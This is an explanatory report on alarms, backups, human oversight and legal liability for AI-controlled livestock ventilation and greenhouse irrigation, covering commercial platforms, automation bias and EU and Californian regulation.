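The threshold has to fall as the birds grow. Newly hatched chicks need air above 30 °C, while older birds need much cooler air, so an alarm set for the first week would sound far too late in the fifth. FarmingUK doesn't explain why the Hose Lodge alarm was set at 37 °C.

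Software can lower the alarm threshold on a schedule, but it shouldn't be free to raise it. Suppose a controller sounds the alarm when the air is 5 °C above the setpoint. If an AI wrongly raises the setpoint from 22 to 32 °C, the alarm threshold also rises, from 27 to 37 °C, and the birds overheat without a warning. A fixed upper limit on a separate device would prevent this.

When an alarm is silent, the house may be fine or the alarm may have lost its connection. The alarm can therefore send a short signal every few minutes to an outside service, which calls the farmer if the signal stops. Someone may also answer an alarm call without fixing the problem, so the alarm should start again if the temperature is still too high ten minutes later.

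Keane advises caution with apps that let farmers operate equipment remotely. A farmer who restarts a fan from home can't see whether someone is working on it.

### False alarms and alarm floods

When one fault sets off many alarms at once, the important one is easy to miss. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a farm with six houses, each with eight fans. If every fan reports its own failure, the farmer receives 48 messages about fans and may overlook the message that the generator failed to start. ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard for process plants such as refineries, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate too high for an operator to manage.

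The usual remedy is to rank alarms by urgency and hold back those that result from a known fault. The farmer would then get one message, "Power lost, generator not running". If the power came back but the fans in one house stayed off, the farmer would need a new alarm for that house.

Frequent false alarms gradually cause people to miss real ones. A farm with three false alarms a week and one real failure every two years has 312 false alarms for each real one. After a few months, the person on duty may stop getting out of bed to check alarms.

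Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but at the assumed warming rate, moving it from 27 to 37 °C delays every real warning by 33 minutes. If the false alarms come from short jumps in the readings, extending the alarm delay from two minutes to five could remove most of them and would make real warnings only three minutes later.

### The response-time budget

A person can prevent harm only if detection, notification, travel and repair together take less time than the harm takes to develop. The table adds up these times for a barn that loses ventilation at 22 °C and for the sunny greenhouse from the earlier example, which loses ventilation when the outdoor temperature is 22 °C.

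All the times are assumptions or follow from assumed warming rates. In both buildings, harm begins at 35 °C and the temperature alarm sounds after two minutes at or above 27 °C. The fan alarm sounds two minutes after the fan motors stop drawing current.

| Minutes | Barn, temperature alarm | Barn, fan alarm | Greenhouse, temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Notification | 3 | 3 | 3 |
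| Travel | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Repair | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **52** | **35** | **54** |
| **Time until 35 °C** | **43** | **43** | **62** |

With only a temperature alarm, help reaches the barn nine minutes too late. The fan alarm saves 17 minutes because it detects the failure before the air warms up. But it would miss closed inlets if the fans kept turning, so the barn needs both alarms.

People have more time to respond to a ventilation failure in a greenhouse than in a livestock house because heat escapes through the greenhouse's cover. A tomato crop would also probably survive a short spell at 35 °C, whereas chickens already close to their heat limit can die quickly.

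The difference is larger at night, when the barn keeps warming but a greenhouse has no sun to overheat it. A heating failure in the greenhouse can still be dangerous in winter. If the farmer takes 10 minutes to wake up and answer the phone and 20 to reach the barn, even with the fan alarm the total is 47 minutes, four more than the birds have.

### Backup that works before anyone arrives

When the total is too long, an automatic backup must restore the air supply before a person arrives. The right backup depends on what has failed.

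A generator that starts automatically protects against a power cut. So do wall panels held shut by electromagnets, because they fall open when the power fails. These safeguards might not have helped at Hose Lodge, where the reported fault was in the computer. With the mains power still on, the generator would have stayed off and the magnets would have kept the panels shut.

A separate thermostat can protect against a computer fault by opening the panels at 30 °C, whatever the computer commands. In the barn example, it would act after about 27 minutes, when the air is still 5 °C below the harmful level. It might also have saved the birds in Nova Scotia, unless the intruder had disabled it too.

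Open panels may not provide enough fresh air for a full shed on a hot, still day. A farmer can check by switching off the fans in warm weather, opening the panels and watching the temperature, with someone ready to restart the fans. The alarm should still sound when the backup takes over, because the birds may have no other protection if the backup fails.

### Which rules would help crops

The EU and the UK don't appear to have a comparable general duty to protect crops with alarms and backup systems. This is partly because animals can suffer, while the loss of a crop is mainly financial. Even Washington State's rules on chemical injection are meant to prevent pollution and injury, not to save the crop.

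Growers can still adopt the livestock rules voluntarily, and which rules are most useful depends on the system. Daily inspection suits field irrigation. A nutrient film system would benefit more from a weekly test of its backup pump, and a greenhouse from an alarm that works without mains power. Inspections and alarms are both too slow for acid dosing.

The English rule on documentation for meat chickens is also worth copying. It can require the keeper to have a detailed description of the production systems in the house. A relief worker in a greenhouse could use a similar document to find out how to open the vents by hand and whom to call.

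### Whether AI improves the alarms

An AI system could learn how temperature, fan power and water use normally change with the animals' age and the weather, then warn of unusual patterns. For example, it might detect that a fan is drawing more power each day and needs repair, so that staff can fix it before it fails. But no published farm trial appears to have measured whether such a system reduces missed or false ventilation alarms.

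At the rate in the earlier example, 50 farms would have 7,800 false alarms a year, so a large reduction would be obvious within weeks. Missed alarms are much harder to measure, because the same farms would have only about 25 real failures a year. If ordinary alarms missed one failure in ten, that would be two or three misses a year, too few to show whether the AI did better or worse.

A developer could therefore show that an AI had reduced the number of alarms without knowing whether it had also started to miss real failures. Researchers could test this by staging failures, for example by switching off fans for a few minutes with people standing by and recording which system detected the problem. Without such tests, it is safer to let the AI add warnings but not silence the fixed temperature alarm.

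## Commercial platforms: approval settings, limits and manual override

A grower who buys an automated controller can use only the limits, alarms and overrides it offers. The three products discussed here differ in these features. Netafim's GrowSphere MAX runs irrigation and fertigation, including in open fields. AROYA's AUTOMAIT waters crops in pots or slabs of substrate, and Source.ag's Irrigation Control does similar work in greenhouses. Most of the evidence about these products comes from manuals, contracts and the makers' figures.

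### What the grower controls

Netafim's *GrowSphere MAX User Manual* (2026) describes a controller that follows programmes and conditions the user chooses. AROYA's and Source.ag's products leave more to AI. In AROYA's *Configuring AUTOMAIT Guardrails*, the grower picks a number from 1 (steer the plants towards fruit) to 10 (steer them towards leaves), and the software then sets when to water and how much. In Source.ag's brochure *Source Irrigation Control*, the grower sets targets for how far the substrate dries out and how salty the drainage is, and the software updates the climate computer's settings every 15 minutes to meet them.

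None of these three products normally waits for a person to approve each watering, so all of them work under human supervision. In the table, "not stated" means that AROYA's guides, or Source.ag's brochure and contract, do not answer the question.

| Question | GrowSphere MAX | AUTOMAIT | Source Irrigation Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides each watering? | The user's programmes and conditions | AI, within the grower's limits | AI, working towards the grower's targets |
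| What limits can the grower set? | How far dosing may depart from the recipe, among others | Watering hours, gaps between waterings, moisture and salt | Targets; fixed limits not stated |
| What happens if the connection fails? | Staff can still operate the controller on site | Not stated; AROYA's ordinary schedules keep running | Needs no constant connection; fallback not stated |
| How long does an override last? | The emergency pause lasts until someone releases the switch | Not stated | Not stated |
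| Can the software reverse it? | Not while the switch is on | Not stated | Not stated |
| What does it log? | Irrigation activity, which subscribers can export | Not stated | Not stated |

### Overrides that last

Netafim's emergency pause is the clearest override of the three. A grower can wire a push switch to the controller for each main pipeline, or one switch for all of them. The pipeline pauses five seconds after someone presses its switch, and only releasing the switch ends the pause. A remote user or a cloud program therefore cannot restart the water while someone is repairing a pipe.

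If the installer chooses a "normally closed" pause switch, pressing it breaks the circuit, so a cut cable also pauses the irrigation. With a "normally open" switch, a cut cable disables the switch, and nobody notices until an emergency. Both types only send a signal to the controller, so the grower still needs a way to cut power to the pump if the controller has crashed or an intruder has rewritten its program.

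Someone may forget an override that has no time limit and leave the crop dry. Automatic expiry would prevent this, but it could start a pump while a worker has a hand in it. A safety stop should therefore last until a person releases it, with repeated reminders that it is still on. A change made for the crop, such as an extra watering, can safely expire after a day.

Source.ag's brochure and contract don't explain what happens if a grower changes a setting directly on the climate computer. If the next update overwrites the change, a setting entered at 10:00 could be gone by 10:15. The risk is realistic, since Koidra had to modify its own greenhouse AI to recognise settings made by other people.

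AROYA's *Irrigation Control Guide* says that the platform has no command for a single irrigation, so the grower has to create a schedule, let it run and then delete it. Anyone who forgets to delete the schedule may water the crop again the next day. The guide covers ordinary schedules and does not mention AUTOMAIT.

### Limits that stop water and limits that start it

AUTOMAIT's limits include a daily cutoff time, which AROYA describes as a "never irrigate after" backstop, and a minimum gap between waterings. Other limits make the system water more, by triggering an extra watering if the substrate becomes too dry or too salty and by setting a maximum gap between waterings.

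These limits protect against underwatering, which Mímir's guard could not do, but with a faulty probe they can cause overwatering. Suppose a moisture probe's reading sticks below the minimum, each watering gives a plant 100 ml, and waterings can start every half hour for ten hours. The system could apply 2 litres in a day to a plant that needs 1 litre. AROYA's list of limits has no maximum daily volume, so the grower would have to enforce one elsewhere, for example with a timer on the pump.

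One of AUTOMAIT's limits guards against a failed drainage sensor. Each morning the system refills the substrate with water until it detects drainage. If it detects none within a set time, it switches to smaller maintenance waterings, so a broken sensor cannot keep the refill going all day.

Netafim's manual describes a limit that would have helped in the earlier acid-dosing example. The user sets the maximum percentage by which the controller may change the programmed dose to correct EC or pH. With a normal acid dose of 1.5 meq/L and an upper limit of 20%, a stuck pH probe could raise the dose to only 1.8 meq/L, which would leave the water at pH 5.4. A limit of 100% would allow a dose of 3 meq/L, which would bring the water to pH 3. On the same screen, the user can choose to control pH from either of two probes or from their average, though one faulty probe can distort the average.

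Limits are also insecure if the passwords that protect them are easy to find. Netafim's manual prints the password for the controller's settings page, and AROYA's guide prints the default password of OpenSprinkler, the controller AROYA works with. Attackers may have used default passwords to get into the Israeli irrigation controllers in 2023.

### When the connection or the payment fails

Under AROYA's ordinary schedules, a controller that loses its connection keeps running the last schedule it received. That protects a crop from drying out, but a grower who pauses the schedule from a phone during the outage may not stop the water. A text message about a fault takes around 15 minutes to arrive, a delay that plants in substrate can usually tolerate but that may be too long for plants in a nutrient film system.

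It is less clear what AUTOMAIT would fall back on if the AI became unavailable. AROYA's *Intelligent Irrigation* advertises that the AI analyses runoff every three minutes and needs no schedule, so the controller may have nothing stored to run. A grower could test this by unplugging the gateway on a mild morning and checking whether the next watering happens.

gros.farm, a small supplier of rule-based irrigation control, is more explicit. Its system has a simplified local schedule for lost connections or missing data, and the company warns that this does not replace emergency automation or equipment protection.

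Netafim may also suspend access to its service if a payment fails, for example because a card has expired (*Digital Farming Subscription Policy*, 2026). *GrowSphere Subscriptions* (2026), a South African price list from the company, includes remote control and fault alerts among the benefits. The policy doesn't state whether alerts stop at once or whether the controller continues its stored programmes. Staff can still reach the controller through its own Wi-Fi, but if alerts have stopped, they may not know that anything is wrong. Alarms that protect a crop should therefore keep working when a payment fails.

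### How well the products work

Source.ag reports in a brochure that growers made no interventions on 91% of days. Dry-down was within the desired range on 87% of days, and drainage EC was within its range on 76%. The brochure does not give the number of greenhouses or the period covered, or compare the results with those of growers.

If all three figures cover the same days, EC was off target on 24% of days, but growers intervened on only 9%. This means that on at least 15% of days, about 55 a year, EC was off target and growers did not intervene. A high share of days without intervention therefore does not prove that none was needed, though waiting may have been sensible because the salt level in a slab changes slowly and the software may already have been correcting it.

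The Dutch company Blue Radix sells a greenhouse AI called Crop Controller. *Rijk Zwaan completes autonomous growing trial* (Vegetable Growers News, 2022) describes a trial at a seed company that compared a department where the software set the heating and ventilation with one controlled manually. The grower found the software's control far more uniform. Uniform control may help a crop, but it doesn't show that yield or profit increased. *Autonomous growing in Ontario* (Snook, 2023) describes tests of the software at three greenhouse companies as promising.

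Tran reports that Koidra's trials at the Ontario cucumber grower produced 28.5% more eggplant and 16.1% more cucumber than compartments that the growers controlled. The larger gain, in eggplant, came from rules based on expert growers' decisions, and only the cucumber trial used reinforcement learning. Each trial compared only two compartments, so differences between them could explain part of the gains.

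A third trial led to a dispute over how to measure efficiency. The AI's crop started about three weeks later, received a third less light and yielded 13% less. A separate measurement and verification report covered only this trial and judged efficiency by yield and lamp electricity. By Koidra's figures, the AI's crop yielded about 17% less per unit of lamp light. Tran objects that this measure ignores sunlight, and calculates that the AI's crop yielded 29% more per unit of total light.

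Dividing yield by light does not make the two crops comparable, though Tran is right that sunlight matters. Plants may use light more efficiently when there is less of it, which would favour the AI's crop. The AI also used 21% less heating while the two crops overlapped, but its plants were younger. Younger plants release less water vapour, so the greenhouse needs less venting to control humidity and loses less heat. Planting both crops on the same day would have avoided most of these problems.

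For field irrigation, the equipment maker Lindsay has compared the soil-moisture predictions of its FieldNET Advisor software with probe readings in more than 50 trials. These comparisons test the accuracy of predictions that inform the software's advice, but not whether farmers who follow that advice save water or grow more.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem the machine did not report. No published study appears to have measured either error among growers who supervise irrigation or greenhouse AI.

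The best-known evidence comes from aviation. In a 1999 experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a flight simulation an aid that was usually right. Participants without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments, which were always correct, showed it was wrong.

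Unlike a pilot, a grower often has hours to check what an automated system is doing, and can touch the substrate or look at the leaves. But the grower may also have a much larger area to supervise. Blue Radix claims, in material carried by the horticultural trade fair GreenTech, that growers can manage four times as many hectares with its product. Someone who divides an eight-hour day evenly between 10 hectares has 48 minutes for each. With 40 hectares, that falls to 12 minutes, and there are four times as many probes that could fail.

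Growers can also trust software too little. Some teams in the 2024 Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge lost profit by restricting their algorithms. Telling people to be more sceptical is therefore not enough. A platform could show the sensor readings behind an unusual command and ask the grower for an independent check, such as weighing a slab. It could also occasionally show a made-up fault, without sending anything to the equipment, and record whether the grower noticed.

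### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task can lose the ability to do it. According to HortiDaily's *Why greenhouse leaders started with autonomous growing*, Blue Radix's customers expect its software to make training new growers easier because nobody would need to explain every menu in the climate computer. That would save time, but growers need those menus when the AI stops working.

Aviation again has better evidence than farming. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on tests of airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

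If growers are similar, they will still be able to open a valve after years of automation but may be slower to judge how much water the crop needs. A day of manual watering would give them more practice with valves than with judging water needs. To practise that judgement, they could write their own irrigation plan once a week before looking at the AI's, and investigate any large differences, since either plan could be wrong.

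### Approving commands or approving limits

Requiring a person to approve every command can stop a bad one before it reaches the equipment, but modern platforms send too many to review individually. Source.ag sends 96 updates a day, which would take more than an hour and a half to review at one minute each. According to HortiBiz's *Autonomous Growing*, Crop Controller plans three days ahead in five-minute steps, or 864 values for each setpoint, and revises the plan every hour.

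Approvals at this rate would soon become routine. If one update in 1,000 were harmful, a grower who reviewed 96 a day would see a harmful one about every ten days. If the grower missed half of them, one would get through about every three weeks. The greenhouse would also run on old settings whenever the grower was asleep or busy.

A fixed limit works without a person staying alert, but it blocks only commands outside its range. If the limits allow a heating setpoint between 10 and 30 °C, the AI can still choose 28 °C on a night when the crop needs 18 °C. Limits of 16 to 20 °C for that night would prevent this, but the grower would have to adjust the limits for the season and the crop.

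Frequent adjustments that are easy to reverse are better supervised within tight limits than approved one by one. The grower's approval is more valuable for widening a limit, because that happens rarely and affects every later command. The software should be able to request a wider limit but not grant itself one. A limit widened temporarily for a heatwave should revert automatically, so that it doesn't stay wide for the rest of the summer.

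According to Agriculture XPRT, an equipment directory, Crop Controller advises on settings and does more if the grower consents. Giving this consent is more like choosing how much authority the system has than approving a command. The grower needs to renew it when the software or the crop changes.

### One model or update on many farms

In *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* (2022), Tzachor and colleagues warned about the safety and security of large-scale agricultural AI. They recommended trying it first in "digital sandboxes", controlled settings where mistakes do little harm.

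Suppose 100 farms each have a 1% chance per year of losing a crop to a software fault. If the farms use unrelated software, about one farm a year loses its crop. If they all share one model and its fault affects everyone, the average is the same, but all 100 lose their crops together about once a century. Sharing a model doesn't change an individual grower's risk, but it exposes an insurer, supermarket or region that depends on those farms to losing all 100 crops at once.

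Crop Controller runs at more than 100 commercial sites, according to Blue Radix. The company's staff monitor greenhouses remotely, which helps when one site has a problem, but a fault that hit many sites at once would be much harder to handle. The greenhouse in the earlier example took 62 minutes to reach 35 °C. If the same fault hit 20 sunny greenhouses watched by one person, and each took ten minutes to fix, that person could fix only six in that time.

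The clearest recent example of a shared failure is the faulty update that the computer security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. No comparable failure of an AI irrigation or greenhouse platform appears to be on the public record.

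Updating a few farms first would limit the damage from a faulty update. Netafim's process makes a simultaneous failure less likely, because someone chooses which controllers receive an update and when. The download takes about two hours, outside irrigation time, and someone then has to start the installation from the controller's screen. But a staged rollout finds only faults that appear during the trial. A trial in March could miss an error in how the software handles 38 °C heat, and the update could reach every farm by July.

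Source.ag updates its model of each greenhouse several times a week, too often to test every change over a whole crop. In its contract, the company promises reasonable efforts to inform customers about updates but gives them no right to stay on an earlier version. Fixed local limits would therefore protect a grower better than advance notice.

A firmware update can also remove those limits. AROYA warns that new firmware will probably return an OpenSprinkler controller to its factory settings, erasing its programmes and restoring the default password. The first schedule that AROYA sends to a controller also deletes every schedule already there, which could include the grower's emergency schedule. Growers should export a copy of the controller's settings and schedules before either step and check the limits afterwards. Neither step would affect a pump timer on a separate device.

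### Who bears the loss

Source.ag's *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), which apply in Canada, the United States and Mexico, make the customer solely responsible for decisions, actions and "failures to act" based on its services. The company does not guarantee crop quality or volume and accepts no liability for faults caused by its hosting providers.

The contract also caps each side's total liability at the charges the customer paid in the six months before the event. Customers normally pay for a year in advance. Suppose a grower with a $1 million crop pays $20,000 on 1 January. If the software ruins the crop in March, the cap is $20,000, or 2% of the loss. If the software ruins it in September, the grower has paid nothing in the previous six months, so the cap, taken literally, is zero. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud, but a grower would have to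 prove one of them.

Netafim's warranty lasts 12 months and excludes crop damage from a malfunction, even if the company knew or should have known that such damage was possible. The company's liability cannot exceed the price of the product. In the terms for another controller, the *AlphaDisc BLE Controller*, Netafim also disclaims responsibility for decisions made in reliance on the platform.

The maker has reasons for such terms. It cannot see whether a grower has cleaned the probes or set a foolish target, and a small fee cannot cover unlimited crop losses. If the software had a 1% chance per year of destroying the $1 million crop, covering that loss in full would cost at least $10,000 a year, half the assumed fee.

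But the grower often has little control over the part that fails. Source.ag's contract makes customers responsible for their decisions, and the same section forbids them to try to discover the algorithms behind the service. Only the company can test a new model before release or hold it back. It would be fairer for growers to bear losses from probes they neglected or limits they widened, and for the maker to bear losses from a faulty update or a command outside the agreed limits. European and Californian law may restrict some of these exclusions of liability.

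Dividing losses this way requires a record of what happened. A useful log would contain the sensor readings, the command the AI proposed, the command that reached the equipment, the software version, and every change to a limit, with the name of the person who made it. Netafim's subscribers can export activity logs to a spreadsheet. Under Source.ag's contract, the customer owns the greenhouse data it supplies, but Source.ag owns the outputs it generates from that data, which seem to include the AI's commands.

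A grower who cancels the contract after losing a crop has ten days from termination to request a backup of the customer data. That backup may not include the AI's commands, so the grower should log them separately on the climate computer from the first day.

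## European and Californian law on automated farm equipment

A supplier's contract may limit its liability to a few months' fees, so a grower who loses a crop may look to the law for more compensation. Four EU laws could apply to an AI that controls irrigation and acid dosing in a commercial greenhouse, but they protect people much better than crops. California's rule on driverless farm equipment does not cover pumps and valves. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to an irrigation AI, so this section relies mostly on the legal texts and official guidance.

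| EU law | What it governs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties on makers and users of AI | In stages; "high-risk" rules from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safe design of machines | From 20 January 2027; extra AI rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
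| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Suppose a tomato company in the Netherlands buys a fertigation unit from one maker and a cloud AI from another. The AI decides when to water and how much acid to add.

### When a farm controller counts as high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI used in equipment is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body.

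The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified the first condition. An AI is a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product sold as a yield optimiser can therefore still be a safety component.

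The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two farming examples. An AI that chooses where to spray chemicals may be a safety component, because it could fail to account for people nearby. An AI in a drone or robot that optimises irrigation is not a safety component, although a footnote makes an exception if its failure could endanger people or property. The Commission wrote the draft in May and consulted on it until 23 July (Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa, *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), the day before the final amendment appeared.

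Acid dosing falls between the two examples. Too much acid in the feed is mainly a risk to the tomatoes, but acid that meets a chlorine-based disinfectant can release toxic chlorine gas. An AI that could cause this would be much more likely to count as a safety component than one that only chooses watering times.

It is less clear whether danger to the crop alone is enough. The amended definition covers the safety of "persons or property", and a crop is property. But the new rule on failures mentions only "health and safety", and the draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss. Acid that kills tomatoes causes physical damage as well as financial loss, so a grower could reasonably argue that the damage counts.

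That argument may not matter, because most dosing equipment would not meet the second condition. The Machinery Regulation's list of machines that need special assessment does not include ordinary irrigation pumps and dosing units, but it does include machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The table applies both conditions to four possible designs.

| What the AI does | Safety component? | Third-party assessment? | High-risk? |
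|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses watering times | Probably not | No | No |
| Sets the acid dose within a fixed cap and interlock | Probably not | No | No |
| Sets the acid dose with nothing else protecting workers | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Detects danger to workers and stops the acid pump | Yes | Yes, if its behaviour is "self-evolving" | Probably |

As a result, an AI added to protect workers could face heavier duties under the AI Act than one that endangers them. But a design that left workers unprotected would still break the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules.

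The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in use clearly fits, but lawyers could disagree about one that its maker trained once and then froze. Source.ag updates its model of each greenhouse several times a week, which makes the model closer to one that keeps learning.

Some makers hoped to avoid high-risk status by following official standards and assessing their own products, which the law allows for some machines. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, concludes that this would not work under the draft guidelines. A wireless controller is also radio equipment, but under the July amendment, an outside assessment required only because of radio interference doesn't make its AI high-risk.

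### The water-supply category

The AI Act also lists uses of AI that are high-risk whatever product the AI belongs to, including use as a safety component in the supply of water. A greenhouse isn't a water supplier just because its controller sends water to plants.

The draft guidelines add another condition for classing AI as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the organisation using the AI must be one that its government has designated a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at a water company but not at a greenhouse. The European Commission's draft examples for water, an AI pressure sensor and an AI that predicts sewage overflows, both concern drinking water.

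Classifying an AI is harder when a company supplies both drinking and irrigation water. An AI that protects the shared pipes could be high-risk, while one that only divides irrigation water among farms probably would not be. A greenhouse connected to the public supply could contaminate it through backflow, but its AI would not be managing that supply.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

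Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state

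Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each command, so human supervision can be enough. It also sets no response time, and a stop button alone would be too slow for the runaway acid dose described earlier. The Act's separate requirements on risk management and robustness would have to cover faults that fast.

The safe state differs between devices, so one button that stops every device would be a poor design for a greenhouse unless a simple watering schedule took over.

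### How the 2026 amendment changed the timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as water supply, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The July amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

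The rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. It's unclear when frequent small updates to a cloud AI add up to a significant change.

The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then have to design these machines so that people can intervene.

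But the amendment doesn't require the Commission to copy Article 26, under which organisations using high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A greenhouse company could therefore have a machine with a well-designed override but no duty under these AI rules to keep anyone ready to use it. Ordinary workplace-safety law would still require the company to protect its staff.

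Growers who use AI that isn't high-risk must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Teaching the night shift how to override the irrigation software would be a sensible way to comply.

### What the Machinery Regulation covers

The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a machine broadly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. Motorised vents and fertigation units with electric pumps fit this definition. It also includes machines that work only once installed in a building, so fixing a fertigation unit to a greenhouse floor doesn't exempt it.

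A greenhouse is a building, not a machine, but its pumps, vents and screens can count as one machine if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole, even if they come from different makers. Whoever combines them then has the manufacturer's duties, even a grower building the system for their own use. A cloud AI sold separately is not normally a machine, but software sold separately to perform a safety function can come under the Regulation.

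Adding an AI to an older dosing unit could also make the person who adds it responsible as the unit's manufacturer. This happens if the change creates a new hazard that the original maker didn't plan for and the unit needs new protective devices as a result. A grower should therefore ask the AI supplier in writing who will assess the combined system.

The Regulation sets several requirements for control systems:

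- Faults in hardware, software or logic must not create hazardous situations.
- The system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard.
- A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. In a greenhouse, this supports keeping safety limits outside the AI's control. The AI could learn a better watering schedule, but it must not learn to exceed a limit that protects workers from acid.

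Makers of such systems must ensure that safety-related decisions can be recorded, and must keep the records for a year. The records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so a grower investigating a dead crop has no automatic right to them.

All these rules depend on the Regulation's definition of a hazard, which is based on injury or damage to health. A dosing unit that reliably protects workers could therefore comply even if it irrigated tomatoes with water at pH 3.

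The Regulation also has rules on supervising autonomous machines, but only mobile ones. A driverless spraying robot must send its supervisor enough information to follow its work and recognise danger. The supervisor must be able to stop or restart it remotely, or move it to a safe position. The robot must not operate when this supervision function is inactive. No equivalent rule covers a fixed acid pump, although the pump may need an emergency stop.

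A separate proposal would amend the Machinery Regulation and six other laws to address digitalisation and technical specifications. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) compares the institutions' positions on it.

### Security duties for connected controllers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, such as an irrigation controller with remote access. From 11 December 2027, the controller's maker must assess its security risks, sell it without known exploitable weaknesses and make its default settings secure. The controller must also protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes and keep essential functions available after an attack.

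These duties address weaknesses found on farms. A controller with the same published password on every unit would be hard to defend as secure by default. The duty to keep essential functions available is a reason to build in a local watering schedule that keeps running when attackers disable the cloud service.

The maker must normally provide free security updates for at least five years. A greenhouse controller may stay in use much longer, and if the maker expects that, it should set a longer support period. A grower should check when support ends before buying, because an unsupported controller may keep watering normally while its security gets worse.

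Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the other duties generally apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after the December 2027 start date.

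The Cyber Resilience Act covers a controller maker's own cloud service if the controller needs it to perform one of its functions. A web-based AI from an unrelated company may fall outside the Act, even if it sends commands to the same pump. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for businesses, which may help makers decide whether the Act covers a particular service.

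The July amendment repeats an existing rule that a high-risk AI system which meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also satisfies the AI Act's security requirements. Neither law requires the tomato company to disconnect an exposed controller.

### Who pays for a dead crop

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without the victim having to prove negligence. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product. A manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

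The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

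If a faulty update causes an acid overdose that kills the tomato company's crop, injures a worker and damages a neighbour's garden, the company cannot recover the value of its crop under the Directive. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's injury | Yes | It is a personal injury |
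| Neighbour's garden plants | Yes | They are private property |
| Tomato crop | No | The company used it only for business |
| Damaged fertigation unit | No, if it was the defective product | The Directive excludes the defective product itself |
| Income from a missed supermarket order | No | It is a purely financial loss |

Makers cannot contract out of this liability, so the limits in the grower's contract don't bind the worker or the neighbour. The company that bought the software is in a weaker position than either.

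National law may still entitle a grower to compensation for a lost crop. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a fire at a Lyon hospital, where a faulty generator part had damaged property used for business. It held that the earlier product liability directive did not stop France from giving businesses a similar right to compensation. The same reasoning probably applies to the new Directive, but a grower's right to compensation could then depend on the country where the crop died.

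Elsewhere, the grower can mainly claim for breach of contract or negligence. The supplier's exclusion clauses can limit a contract claim, though some national courts refuse to enforce unfair standard terms even between businesses. A negligence claim requires proof that the supplier was careless and that this killed the crop. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make this easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

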